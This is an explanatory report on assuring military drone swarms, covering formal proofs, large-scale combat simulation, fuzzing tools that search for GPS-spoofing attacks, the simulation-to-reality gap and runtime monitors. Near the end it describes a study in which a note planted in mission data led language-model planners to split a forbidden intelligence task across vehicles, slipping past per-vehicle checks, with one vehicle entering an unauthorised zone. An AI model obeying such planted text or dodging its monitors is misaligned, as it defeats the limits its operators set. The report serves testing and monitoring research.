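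The failure was easy to foresee because the robots moved at random, had no rule about the exit, and weren't affected by the tape marking the zones on the floor. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest putting a radio beacon at the exit and programming the robots to avoid it, in effect a geofence. In this case, the proof step would show that a limit was missing, and the enforcement step would add it.

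Building the model from simulation data makes it more realistic but limits what PRISM can find. PRISM examined every path through the model, but the model contained only what happened in the simulated trials. A jam too rare to occur in those trials would be missing, and averaging would almost erase one that occurred only once.

### Learned controllers

Engineers increasingly train neural networks to fly drones instead of writing the rules by hand. Nobody can guarantee how such a network will behave by inspecting its millions of parameters. But a barrier filter can check a program's commands regardless of how they were produced, so it can be used on a trained network just as the Robotarium uses it on code from outside users. If the filter's assumptions hold, the drone stays within the limit even when the network's commands are wrong or malicious.

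Crowding remains a problem for safety filters. In the 2026 simulations of drones claiming places in a formation, the filter sometimes found no safe move when drones crowded together. A network trained on a small group could easily cause the same crowding in a larger group.

Researchers have also trained networks to act as the barrier function, which is difficult to design by hand for vehicles with complicated motion. Songyuan Zhang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published one such method, GCBF+, in 2025. They trained the barrier function and the controller on small groups, then tested them in simulation with up to 1,024 units. Their theorem covers groups of any size if the learned function satisfies the barrier condition in every situation. Training checks that condition only in a sample of situations, so good test results are evidence that it holds elsewhere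 but don't prove it.

### What a proof covers

A formal proof applies to a model of the swarm and holds only if the model's assumptions do. For a proof that units will stay a minimum distance apart, these include accurate positions, sufficient braking and neighbours that also act to avoid collisions. For a proof of a group property, they may include identical units, movement on a grid and messages that arrive. A correct proof may therefore not apply to a swarm with worn motors or a faulty software update. Engineers need checks during operation to detect when an assumption has failed, and an assurance case has to give evidence that the assumptions are reasonable for the intended mission.

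An enemy makes safe behaviour harder to guarantee by looking for the assumptions that are easiest to break. Most of the models described here do not include an enemy, and Abeywickrama and colleagues list controllers that can respond to adversarial surroundings as a challenge for future work. Engineers can add an enemy to a model by giving it a set of permitted actions and searching every sequence of them. This covers an enemy that adapts, but only within that set, and it adds many more states to search.

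If the enemy could block any radio message in the example with two drones and one target, claiming the target by radio would not reliably prevent a double attack, however the designers adjusted the timing. A rule that allowed only the holder of a single, uncopyable permit to attack the target would still prevent one. If the enemy could also shoot down the permit's holder, the swarm would still never attack twice, but it might not attack at all.

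## What can simulation at full scale show, and what does it miss?

Flying a thousand drones to see whether they collide would be slow, expensive and dangerous, but a computer can simulate thousands of such flights overnight. An agent-based simulation tracks every unit separately and applies each unit's rules step by step. Scale simulation means running it with as many units as are meant to be deployed, under many conditions, to find failures that small tests miss.

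A simulation can include gusts, radio delays and worn motors, which would make most formal proofs unmanageable. But it covers only the cases somebody runs, and a simulated drone may not behave like a real one.

### How to test a thousand drones on a computer

Testers need models of the drones, the radio links between them, possible faults and the opponent. The drone model covers how fast a drone can turn and brake and how accurately it estimates its position. Ideally, this model also runs the same control code as the real drone. The link model determines which messages arrive and how late. The fault model should include single motor failures as well as jamming and other causes that affect many drones at once. The opponent needs its own rules, because feedback between two swarms appears only when both can react.

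At each time step, the computer gives every unit its sensor readings and messages, runs its rules, moves it and checks for collisions and hits. Two drones closing at 40 metres per second get 4 metres closer in a tenth of a second, so with steps that long they could pass through each other between checks. Testers therefore shorten the step until the results stop changing.

They then repeat the mission under different conditions. Suppose they try five values each for the number of drones, the wind, the position error, the share of messages lost and the number of attackers. That makes 3,125 combinations, or 312,500 runs with 100 random starts for each. If a run takes one minute, the full set would take 217 days on one processor, but about five hours on a thousand.

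Mission success alone is a poor measure, because a swarm can find its targets even if its drones nearly collide several times. Testers should also record the smallest gap between any two drones, how long drones spend blocked, and how many tasks have more drones than they need.

Testers can estimate *R*, the average number of further engagements that each engagement triggers, by running the same battle twice with the same random numbers, adding one mistaken shot to the second run and counting the extra engagements. Any small change can alter a battle by chance, so they would have to average the difference over many pairs of runs.

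### Early combat models

Armed forces have used agent-based models since at least the 1990s. Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, the US Navy's research centre for operational analysis, built an early one called ISAAC. *A Concise User's Guide to ISAAC-FL* calls it a "toy model" of land combat. Ilachinski meant it to illustrate how some features of a battle can emerge from many decentralised interactions, without a commander planning them.

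Its successor was EINSTein. *Exploring self organized emergence in an agent-based synthetic warfare lab* (Ilachinski, 2003) presents it as a way to study basic processes of war. CNA used EINSTein to examine a range of small-unit ground battles. According to CNA's guide to the software, analysts set simple relationships between agents, run the model many times and look for behaviour that conventional deterministic models would not produce.

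These models helped analysts understand combat, which is much easier than showing that a particular weapon is safe. *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017) warned that nobody can test every state of an autonomous system, and that test practice at the time couldn't deal with emergent behaviour. It added that a system that keeps learning would need periodic retesting, because earlier results would no longer describe it.

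### An uneven battle between equal swarms

The Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 drones at once in 2015. In March 2026, a team led from the school published a much larger set of simulations. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulates a battle between two swarms, an underwater search and a chase. The team wanted formulas that planners could use to work out how many drones a mission needs, and how far better weapons or sensors could make up for having fewer.

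In the battle, attackers fly towards a valuable target and defenders take off from it to stop them. Distances are in arbitrary units. Drones on the same side attract each other when they are 2 to 3 units apart and repel each other when closer. Defenders head for the centre of the attacking swarm, while attackers steer away from any defender within 6 units.

Each drone fires at the nearest enemy. Its kill rate is highest at point-blank distance. The rate falls to about a third of the maximum at the weapon's stated range and about 5 per cent at twice that range.

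Clark and colleagues show one battle of 40 drones against 40, with identical weapons, flight characteristics and spacing rules. Only the attackers avoided their opponents, which made the fight uneven. They spread out and flew around the defenders, which ended up chasing them. The attackers destroyed all 40 defenders and the target.

A buyer comparing the two drones' specifications would have expected a draw. Clark and colleagues attribute the result to the avoidance rule, but the two sides also had different destinations. Repeating the battle with avoidance switched off would show how much of the advantage came from that rule.

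#### Reducing thousands of battles to a formula

The team then varied the number of drones, their rates of fire and the ranges of their weapons. The values listed in the paper make about 5,000 combinations, and the team averaged the results from five random starts for each.

To find a pattern in the results, the researchers used dimensional analysis, a method from physics. The share of attackers that survive can't depend on whether range is measured in metres or feet, so it can depend only on combinations of inputs whose units cancel, such as one side's range divided by the other's. This leaves fewer things to vary. In the underwater search, for example, six inputs combine into four ratios, so trying ten values of each takes 10,000 combinations instead of a million.

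The team guessed that only the ratio between the two sides' rates of fire would matter. Dimensional analysis alone didn't guarantee this, because a drone that fires faster gets more shots at an enemy flying past, even if the enemy also fires faster. But when the team changed both rates and kept their ratio constant, the results were almost identical.

For each combination of settings, the team calculated an effective size for the attacking swarm, which is roughly the number of defenders at which the battle turns. If *N* is the number of attackers, *f* their rate of fire divided by the defenders' rate, and *r* the defenders' weapon range divided by the attackers', the effective size is about

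*E* = 5 *N* *f*^0.6 e^(−1.8*r*)

Nearly all the attackers survive when there are far fewer defenders than *E*, and almost none survive when there are far more. Doubling the defenders' rate of fire reduces *E* by only about a third, so it helps less than doubling their number.

The formula works only when *r* is above about 0.6. When the defenders' range was very short, the effective size of the attacking swarm rose by a factor of 10 to 100. Clark and colleagues think this is probably because the attackers keep a certain distance from the defenders, whose weapons must reach that far. In the model, weapons lose effectiveness gradually with distance, so the weapon settings alone give no sign of such a sharp threshold.

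#### Choosing between two defenders

The paper describes a planner who expects 50 attackers, each with a rate of fire of 1 and a range of 6. Two types of defender are available, one that fires faster and one with a longer range. Clark and colleagues estimate that the defenders need about twice the effective size of the attacking swarm to win. Putting their numbers into the formula gives these results.

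| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's rate of fire | 2 | 1 |
| Defender's range | 4 | 6 |
| *f*^0.6 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 5 e^(−1.8*r*) | 1.51 | 0.83 |
| Effective size of the 50 attackers | 50 | 41 |
| Defenders needed | 99 | 83 |

Option B is therefore cheaper unless its drones cost over 20 per cent more each than option A's. Once the team has fitted the formula, a planner can make this comparison with a calculator.

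Several things could make the answer wrong. The curve the team fitted to its simulated battles puts the share of attackers that survive at about 1/(1 + (*D*/*E*)²), where *D* is the number of defenders. If *D* is twice *E*, a fifth of the attackers survive, or ten out of 50. The curve is approximate, and the simulated battles may reach zero survivors sooner than it predicts, so a planner who must stop every attacker should simulate the chosen force directly.

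Option A's *r* of 0.67 is also close to the limit of the formula. If its weapon's range turned out to be 3.5 instead of 4, *r* would fall below 0.6 and the estimate of 99 defenders could be much too low.

The model also removes drones only when an enemy shoots them. Defending drones that crowded together and collided would not be lost, so 83 is the number needed if no defenders crash or break down. An average of five starts can reveal a trend across thousands of settings, but it is a poor guide to how often a battle at one setting goes badly. Clark and colleagues suggest that future work measure how far individual runs differ from the average.

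### Searching and chasing

The underwater study used far more repetition. Between four and 20 vehicles divide a search area into strips, and each sweeps its own strip back and forth with sonar. Vehicles can fail or hit a mine at random. If one is lost, its data goes with it unless it has already passed the data to a neighbour. Clark and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations at each setting, which came to 6.48 million with data sharing and 3.24 million without, or 9.72 million in total. (The paper's conclusion speaks of "over two million" simulations for all three scenarios, which doesn't match these figures.)

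Here the effective size of the swarm is

*E* = *N* *s* / (*k* *A*)

where *N* is the number of vehicles, *s* the range of their sonar, *A* the area, and *k* the average number of losses per metre that a vehicle travels. When vehicles share data, *N* − 1 replaces *N*. With sharing, the swarm covers nearly everything once *E* reaches 1. Without sharing, *E* has to exceed 10.

Suppose the area is 2 square kilometres, the sonar reaches 20 metres and one vehicle is lost, on average, for every 10 kilometres travelled. With sharing, 11 vehicles are enough. Each has to travel about 4.5 kilometres to sweep its strip, so more than a third will be lost, but their neighbours have some of their data and can finish the strips. Without sharing, the mission needs more than 100 vehicles, so that each strip is short enough for its vehicle to have a good chance of finishing it. The simulations stopped at 20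 vehicles, so the figure of more than 100 is extrapolated from much smaller swarms.

The model probably overstates the benefit of sharing somewhat, because every vehicle in it learns of a loss immediately. In practice, news would pass from one strip to the next as neighbours met at the boundary, so a vehicle might begin its next sweep without knowing that a strip farther away needed searching.

The Service Academies Swarm Challenge, the 2017 student tournament, inspired the third study. Attackers scatter in random directions at random speeds, and defenders have to get within range of each one. At every time step, software takes the attackers in order, starting with the one that has gone farthest, and assigns each the nearest free defender. Two defenders chase the same attacker only when there are defenders to spare.

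The defending swarm's effective size grew as the number of defenders to the power 3/2, so doubling the number of defenders almost tripled it. This method needs perfect communication or perfect knowledge of where everyone is. Clark and colleagues leave the study of lost messages, delays and limited bandwidth to future work, although these are the conditions that cause duplication in a real swarm.

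The team also tried planning all the defenders' paths in advance to keep the total distance short. In one case, five of the ten defenders caught every attacker while the rest stayed at base. Preliminary results suggest that if the number of attackers grew eightfold, this method would need about twice as many defenders, while the simpler method would need about four times as many. However, calculating the paths may take too long for use during a fight.

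Clark and colleagues stress that all these formulas describe their models, and that checking the models against real drones is a separate task. If engineers changed the avoidance rule or the way weapons lose effectiveness with distance, they would have to rerun the simulations and refit the formulas.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Most random runs of a reasonably good swarm end well, so testers can use a lot of computing time and learn little. It is more efficient to use software to search for conditions that make the swarm fail. In *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017) proposed evolving the environments in which simulated robots had to work. They noted that people often assume swarms are dependable on little evidence.

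Later tools use fuzzing, a method that software companies use to find bugs. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly, changing the input slightly each time, and checks whether the program crashes. Most fuzzers pursue a change further if it makes the program run code that earlier inputs missed. This doesn't work well for drones, because they run nearly all their code within seconds and then repeat it with different positions and speeds as inputs.

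#### SwarmFlawFinder

In *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, Jung, Ahad and colleagues replaced this measure with one based on cause and effect. Their tool sends one or more hostile drones near a simulated swarm, without ramming it. It then repeats the mission with small changes to work out how much each drone's movements depended on the hostile drones, the rest of the swarm and the obstacles. It uses the results to guide its search towards attacks that make the swarm behave in new ways.

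The team tested four published algorithms for navigation, search and rescue for 24 hours each, using swarms of four to 15 drones. A mission failed if a drone crashed into an obstacle or another member of the swarm, or if the mission took more than about twice its usual time. The tool found 42 flaws, and the algorithms' developers confirmed all of them.

In one search algorithm, drones were so sensitive to outside objects that they crashed into each other while avoiding those objects. The same algorithm assigned tasks by bidding but didn't exclude crashed drones, so the swarm could give a task to a crashed drone and wait for it indefinitely. In a navigation algorithm, the force pulling a stray drone back to its group grew with distance until it outweighed the force keeping the drone away from walls. This case of attraction outweighing repulsion was found by a machine, in code written by someone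 else.

Jung and colleagues also wrote fixes, and the developers confirmed 34 of them. Many were small. For example, the team changed only one setting, from 0.319 to 0.219, to stop drones crashing into each other while dodging an intruder. But two fixes for the navigation algorithm conflicted, and both flaws remained until the team adjusted the settings by hand. Another fix kept stray drones from hitting walls but often left the swarm stuck, so it needed a further fix. Testers therefore have to repeat the search after every repair.

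#### Moving one drone by five metres

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) developed SwarmFuzz, which looks for ways to make a swarm crash by falsifying one drone's satellite position. The extended 2026 study, *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, applies it to two flocking algorithms, one from 2002 and one from 2018. The 2018 algorithm had flown on 30 real drones, so it is almost certainly the one Vásárhelyi and colleagues used in their flights.

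Suppose a drone normally passes an obstacle on the left. If false signals draw one of its neighbours aside for the whole mission, the drone follows and passes on the right. Some shorter attack should then make it fly straight into the obstacle. To find that duration, the software tries an attack lasting half the mission, checks which side the drone passes on, and keeps halving the range of possible durations until the drone hits the obstacle.

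Without interference, no mission ended in a collision. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 100 simulated missions in which the software found an attack that made other drones crash or get stuck.

| Algorithm and false shift in position | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 algorithm, 5 metres | 28 | 42 | 83 |
| 2018 algorithm, 10 metres | 49 | 65 | 94 |
| 2002 algorithm, 5 metres | 61 | 87 | 97 |
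| 2002 algorithm, 10 metres | 75 | 99 | 100 |

A shift of 5 or 10 metres is small enough to pass most defences as ordinary positioning error. Larger swarms were more vulnerable, partly because all the swarms started within the same 50-metre range, which made the larger ones denser. These results don't show how vulnerable a swarm of 15 would be with three times the space of a swarm of five.

The study also shows the value of a guided search. With five drones and a 10-metre shift, an earlier version of the tool found an attack in 49 per cent of missions, while a random search found one in 8 per cent. But the same version found no failures in the 2002 algorithm, because it targeted the wrong drones. The newer version found failures in most of that algorithm's missions. A search may therefore find no failures simply because it was a poor search.

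#### Other searches

*RSFuzz* (2024) also sends attack drones near a swarm, but guides its search by how close the swarm comes to breaking limits on its behaviour. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* examines how false data affects two collision-avoidance methods, including ORCA, in which two drones each make half of a correction. It reports five design flaws and finds that one piece of false data can push robots off course or make them collide. The study tested its attacks on small real drones as well as in two simulators, so the flaws are less likely to exist only in software.

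Adaptive stress testing also takes into account how likely each failure is. Mykel Kochenderfer, Ritchie Lee and colleagues developed it in the 2010s to find near misses in simulations of an airliner collision-avoidance system. At each step, a learning program chooses disturbances such as gusts and sensor errors. It gains points for causing a failure and loses points for using unlikely disturbances. A crash that takes three independent gusts, each with a 1 in 10 chance, has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and ranks well above one that takes a single gust with a 1 in a million chance. Engineers can then start with the most likely failures.

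None of these searches measures how often a swarm will fail in use. Software found the 42 flaws after days of attempts to trigger them, and some might never occur by accident. But an enemy can also search for weaknesses, so a military designer can't ignore a flaw just because it is rare.

### What does a clean record prove?

Estimating a failure rate takes random runs. If each run has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

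*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 independent runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. At that rate, a force that flew 2,000 missions a year would expect a failure about every 20 months. Testers would need three million clean runs to bring the limit down to one in a million.

The number of runs at each setting also matters. If testers spread 10,000 runs evenly over 100 combinations of wind, jamming and swarm size, each gets only 100 runs, and its limit is 3 per cent. The limit would be 0.03 per cent with 10,000 runs at every setting, as in the underwater search, and 45 per cent with five, as in the battle. The 45 per cent figure comes from the exact formula, because the rule of three is inaccurate for so few runs.

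Engineers also have to restart the count whenever they change the software, because a repair can create a new failure. Runs from a deliberate search can't count towards the total, because the search software selects them for being dangerous.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to the conditions simulated. In the SwarmFuzz study, 100 missions without interference produced no collisions, so a tester could correctly have put the failure rate under those conditions below 3 per cent. When an attacker could shift one drone's apparent position by 5 metres, the software found a way to cause a failure in 28 to 97 per cent of missions.

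### How well does simulation predict real swarms?

Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes it as many smaller gaps, each caused by a physical effect that the simulator represents badly or leaves out. According to *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), a workshop report, faults still turn up in the field after extensive simulation, and many faults found in simulation are unlikely to occur in the field.

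The largest test of swarm simulation had discouraging results. *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) compared a simulator's predictions with the real scores of 1,021 control programs from seven earlier studies, covering 45 missions. Software or people had designed all the programs with the help of that simulator, and all had run on real e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled robots.

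The simulator's typical error was as large as the real score. For example, if the robots collected 10 objects, the simulator might have predicted 20. In Ligot and Birattari's comparisons of pairs of programs, the simulator correctly predicted the better real-world performer 47 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

Much of the error came from one kind of program. The typical prediction was off by about five times the real score for neural networks evolved in simulation, but by less than a third of the real score for programs written by people. The success rate in comparing pairs was low partly because many pairs came from similar design methods and performed about equally well. But even when the methods were of different kinds, the simulator chose correctly only 51 per cent of the time.

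The tests used small ground robots and measured how well they did their tasks, not how often they collided, so the error for drones could be larger or smaller. Even so, the results give strong reason not to use the same simulator both to design a swarm and to judge it.

#### Rules that fit the simulator too closely

When software tunes a control program over thousands of simulated runs, the program may come to depend on quirks of the simulator. For example, if simulated robots always slide smoothly off each other after a bump, the software may select a program that uses bumps to spread the robots out, and real robots running it will jam.

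Ligot and Birattari tested whether this explained their results. Their second simulator predicted real scores much better, with a typical error of about half the real score, and its scores correctly identified the better of two programs 54 per cent of the time. If it were simply more realistic, programs designed in it should also have worked better on real robots. They used two design methods to produce 80 programs, half in each simulator, and ran them on 20 robots.

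| Design method | Average loss when designed in the first simulator | Average loss when designed in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Combining ready-made behaviours | 29% | 25% |
| Evolving neural networks | 81% | 86% |

The loss, meaning the drop from the simulated score to the real one, depended heavily on the design method and only slightly on the choice of simulator. So the second simulator's advantage in the first test probably arose because the programs hadn't adapted to its quirks. A swarm buyer could therefore ask for results from a simulator that the developer has never used for tuning.

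#### Air, radio and other missing effects

Some of the missing effects matter mainly when drones are close together, so tests of a single drone won't reveal them. A half-kilogram quadcopter with four 13-centimetre propellers hovers by pushing air down through them at about 6 metres per second. A second drone passing just below flies into this downdraught. If a simulator treats drones as points that keep their distance, it will show the lower one passing safely.

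Radio poses a similar problem, because many simulators drop a fixed share of messages, such as 1 per cent, however many drones are transmitting. Suppose each drone sends ten messages a second on a shared channel and each message takes a thousandth of a second. Twenty drones would use a fifth of the channel's capacity, while 200 would need twice its capacity. A simulation of 200 drones that used the loss rate measured with 20 would therefore miss the kind of overload that struck the OFFSET swarm.

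Simplifying how individual drones move can make a simulated group behave differently from a real one. In the Bordeaux flights, for example, the drones switched abruptly to aligned flight at a higher setting than in simulation. A formal model built from simulation data will also contain such errors.

Testers may also overlook the robots' safety features. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), the simulator left out a layer of hardware protection that affected real robots when they met each other. Missions in which robots rarely met were hardly affected, and in a mission about controlling speed, the real robots did better than the simulated ones. The general behaviour remained recognisable in all but one case, so a simulation can correctly predict a swarm's general behaviour while misjudging how well it will perform.

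#### An opponent nobody has met

The opponent is probably the hardest part to model, because testers can't measure it beforehand and it may change after the first fight. Clark and colleagues' simulated attackers always steer around defenders in the same way. A real enemy might instead send a few drones to draw the defenders off, then attack from the other side. A planner couldn't rely on the estimate of 83 defenders for that battle.

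Testers can simulate many kinds of opponent and use a guided search to find the most damaging one. This tests the swarm harder than a fixed script does, but the search covers only the actions that its designers allow. SwarmFuzz, for example, assumes that the attacker can mislead one drone but can't read or alter the swarm's messages, so it would not find an attack that falsified those messages.

### Combining simulation with real flights

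If one simulator is unreliable, running the same program in several can help. Ligot and Birattari made random changes to their simulator and took the median result for each program. With 50 altered versions, the prediction error was 28 per cent lower than with one. Using more than 50 did not improve the predictions.

Ligot and Birattari expect such methods to reduce the number of physical tests but never to replace them. A program whose score drops sharply when the simulated noise changes slightly probably isn't worth flying, but one that passes still needs a flight test.

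Vega and colleagues go further and accept that their simulator will often be wrong. They measured how real robots moved, built a model that needed little computing power, and ran 56 simulations to map which settings should produce a rotating circle. They used the map to choose their physical experiments and, despite its errors, found both of the behaviours they wanted within the first few attempts on real robots. Testers of a military swarm could use such a map to decide which settings to try in a limited number of flights, especially near a boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.

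Testers can also fly a few real drones among many simulated ones. *Integrated system architecture with mixed-reality user interface for virtual-physical hybrid swarm simulations* describes a system that combines physical and virtual robots in one swarm. Suppose testers fly eight real drones and simulate 92 more. The computer sends the real drones the positions of their simulated neighbours, and they respond as if they were in a swarm of 100. Real wind, motors and positioning errors then affect how they react to their neighbours, and a "collision" with a simulated drone damages nothing.

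Ninety-two of that swarm's drones exist only in software, so only 28 of its 4,950 pairs consist of two real drones. Another 736 pairs have one real and one simulated drone, and the remaining 4,186 have two simulated drones. Simulated drones produce no downwash and add no traffic to the radio channel. Testers could partly correct for the missing radio traffic by having spare transmitters on the ground send as many messages as the simulated drones would. They would have to fly real drones close together to measure the effect of downwash.

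## What can monitors catch while a swarm is operating?

A runtime monitor is software that checks a system's behaviour during operation and triggers a safe response when the system approaches or breaks a limit. It needs a stated property, such as "no two drones come within 10 metres of each other", and a measurement, such as the distance to each neighbour. It also needs a threshold at which to act and a response, such as braking.

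*SwarmNxt* describes a simple monitor that lands a drone if it leaves a set zone or if its estimated position becomes too uncertain. The second check matters because a drone without a reliable position estimate can't detect whether it has left the zone. Monitors can also check whether something happens within a time limit. In an example from *Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata* (2025), a drone that becomes isolated must regain contact with the swarm or a ground station within one second.

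A monitor doesn't need to identify the cause of a problem, so it can catch a failure that no proof or simulation covered. This works only if somebody has specified the right property to check and the swarm can measure it.

### Handing control to a simpler program

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed, lets a drone fly its mission with a complex advanced controller that nobody has been able to verify. A much simpler, verified baseline controller only keeps the drone safe. A decision module switches to the baseline controller when the advanced one might soon cause a safety violation.

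Suppose two drones must stay at least 10 metres apart. They are closing at 20 metres per second, and each can accelerate or brake at 4 metres per second squared. If both brake, they need 25 metres to stop, so the baseline controllers must take over before the gap falls to 35 metres. But the decision modules check only at intervals, and between checks the advanced controllers might accelerate the drones towards each other. To allow for this, the decision modules must switch at about 39 metres with ten checks a second, or at 83 metres with one check a second, so slow monitoring interrupts the mission much earlier.

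In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues give every unit its own copy of all three programs. One drone can be in baseline mode while its neighbours continue the mission. The drone returns to the advanced controller only when it has enough margin for several more checks, so that it doesn't keep switching back and forth. Mehmood and colleagues use barrier functions to prove that the whole group stays safe if every unit runs this system, the group starts in a safe state, and each unit can accurately sense its neighbours' positions and velocities.

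*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) shows how such a monitor can catch a design error. A collision-avoidance program intended for two aircraft let two of three simulated aircraft pass within 53 metres of each other. When the monitor enforced a minimum separation of 457 metres, the closest pass was 488 metres. In a scenario with four aircraft, the original program kept them more than 1,600 metres apart without the monitor, so a tester who had tried only that scenario would have missed the fault.

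### Eight drones sent to the same point

Few researchers have tried such monitors outdoors. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* surveyed 330 papers on controlling and checking groups of robots. Only 8 per cent of the papers included outdoor experiments, and only 1 per cent used more than three aircraft.

In the paper's own test, eight drones received a deliberately wrong command to fly to the same point at the same altitude. Each drone's small onboard computer calculated a box containing every position the drone could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. If a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it braked and hovered until the ground station told it to continue. None of the drones collided.

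Each check took about half a second, mostly for radio transmission. Calculating the box took about 5 milliseconds. On average, each drone received about 60 per cent of the messages it should have. If losses are independent, a drone has a 2.6 per cent chance of missing four messages in a row from the same neighbour, which would leave it without an update for about two seconds. Jamming would cause much longer gaps. In the second round of flights, the slowest messages took 1.9 to 2.8 seconds to arrive, by which time about half or more of the four-second forecast was out of date.

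The onboard computers could in theory have checked a swarm of 3,968 drones, but the radio network would have become overloaded long before that.

The boxes can also cause false alarms, because the test compares all the positions each drone could occupy during the four seconds, even if they would occupy them at different times. At 10 metres per second, a drone's box stretches at least 40 metres ahead. If one drone follows 20 metres behind another at that speed, their boxes overlap even though the gap isn't shrinking. More computing time wouldn't fix this, but it can prevent other false alarms by making the boxes tighter. In one example, two drones appeared to be at risk of colliding after 1 millisecond of calculation, but not after 50 milliseconds.

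### What a drone can't see by itself

Crowding, duplicated tasks and a spreading chain of fire can all occur while every drone stays within its own limits.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Language models planned the tasks of four vehicles, which had orders not to build a complete intelligence profile of a facility. An enemy planted a note in the mission data telling them to divide the work. One vehicle collected coordinates, another took pictures, a third recorded communications and the fourth mapped access routes. Each vehicle sent no more than 300 bytes, below its own limit of 500, but together they exceeded the swarm's limit of 900. One vehicle also entered a sensitive zone without authorisation.

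A monitor that combined all the vehicles' reports detected these three violations, while the monitors on individual vehicles detected none of them. The same approach could catch two drones claiming one target. Kekatos and colleagues say that a monitor for a small group should check for duplicated tasks, among other things.

Designers can get information about the group in three ways, each with its own weakness.

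| Source of information | Delay | Radio traffic | Effect of jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A central observer | Time for reports to arrive and orders to return | Reports from every unit | The observer loses sight of jammed units |
| Neighbours sharing estimates | Grows with the number of radio hops | Messages between neighbours | Separated groups may reach different answers |
| Signs that each unit can sense nearby | Very short | None if the unit uses its own sensors | Little, unless it also affects the sensors |

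If 500 drones each send a 50-byte report to a central observer ten times a second, they use 2 megabits per second of bandwidth before any relaying. Verbruggen notes that sending reports through a leader instead adds delay, especially when the swarm has several layers of command.

Sharing estimates between neighbours removes the need for a central observer. But if a message takes a tenth of a second per hop, information takes two seconds to cross a swarm 20 hops wide. The calculations can also be slow. *Monitoring Diameters of Causal Communication Graph with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (2026) tested a monitor that checks whether messages can reach one particular unit through a short enough chain of others. With 50 units, each step took 142 milliseconds on average, which is acceptable only for slow-moving systems, according to the paper. Checking the chains between every pair of units would be impractical.

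Monitors can most quickly measure signs of trouble close to each drone. If a drone normally has four neighbours within 40 metres and now has twelve, it is probably in a crowd. But counting neighbours won't detect two drones approaching the same target from opposite sides of a hill.

Robots can also use local sensing to spot a broken neighbour. *Bugs with Features* (2025) warns that healthy robots can become "anchored" to one that has stopped, because their rules keep them close to it. If the stopped robot keeps broadcasting normally, its messages may not reveal the fault, but a neighbour with a camera can compare how it moves with how it should move. Faults that come and go are harder to catch because a slow check may miss them. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025), robots organise themselves into a hierarchy and monitor each other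 to find such faults early.

### Missing and false reports

A central monitor can give a false all-clear when reports go missing. When Kekatos and colleagues dropped one important report or jammed one vehicle, an ordinary central monitor missed three violations in total and gave the all-clear. Their own system did not give a false all-clear for any of them. It numbers the reports, so a gap shows that one is missing, and it uses a clock at the mission centre to detect when a vehicle has stopped reporting. In either case, it changes an unsupported all-clear to "unknown".

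They repeated the test in 500 randomised missions, each with a real violation and one lost report. The ordinary monitor wrongly reported no violation every time, while theirs never did. This result follows largely from the test's design, because the lost report was one the monitor needed to detect the violation. The commander still has to decide what to do about an "unknown" result, and an enemy with a jammer can cause these at will.

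The system also relies on vehicles to report their own actions accurately, and false position data can make those reports wrong even when every radio works. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a method for detecting false signals that shift all the drones by the same amount, using a few reference units whose positions can be checked independently. The detection rate fell from 100 per cent to between 17 and 36 per cent when those units could fail together.

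### Recognising a pattern

Some researchers have tried to detect emergent behaviour itself, without setting a separate limit for each kind of failure. Work published in 2018 aimed to recognise coordinated behaviour in an enemy swarm quickly enough to disrupt it. It measured emergence with a divergence, a number that describes how far one probability distribution is from another.

Suppose a swarm's headings are normally spread evenly over the four quarters of the compass. If 85 per cent of the drones then head north and 5 per cent in each of the other three directions, a common version of this measure rises from 0 to about 1.15 bits. The rise shows that the drones have aligned, but not whether they are attacking or flying home.

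A monitor also needs a definition of normal behaviour. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) looks for hostile robots in a swarm that spreads out to watch an area. The paper explains that this is difficult because each robot's normal movement depends on the shape of the area and the positions of all the others, so an odd movement may be a correct response to a neighbour.

*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) describes recognition as a process in which software turns observations into information, reduces the information to a few markers, and checks whether the markers fall within the range that defines a named behaviour. Such a system can recognise behaviours like milling or flocking only if someone has defined them first. Kekatos and colleagues list the same weakness in their own system, which would miss a harmful objective that the mission's rules don't mention.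 An alarm for anything unusual would cover more cases but also produce more false alarms.

### Eighteen false alarms an hour

Even a very accurate monitor can raise too many alarms in a large swarm. If 500 drones each make ten checks a second, they make 18 million checks an hour. A false-alarm rate of one in a million checks then gives 18 false alarms an hour.

At 18 false alarms an hour, stopping the whole swarm for 30 seconds each time would take up nine minutes of every hour, while making just one drone hover would have little effect on the swarm. If a real danger also arises once an hour and the monitor always catches it, only one alarm in 19 is real, and an operator may learn to dismiss them.

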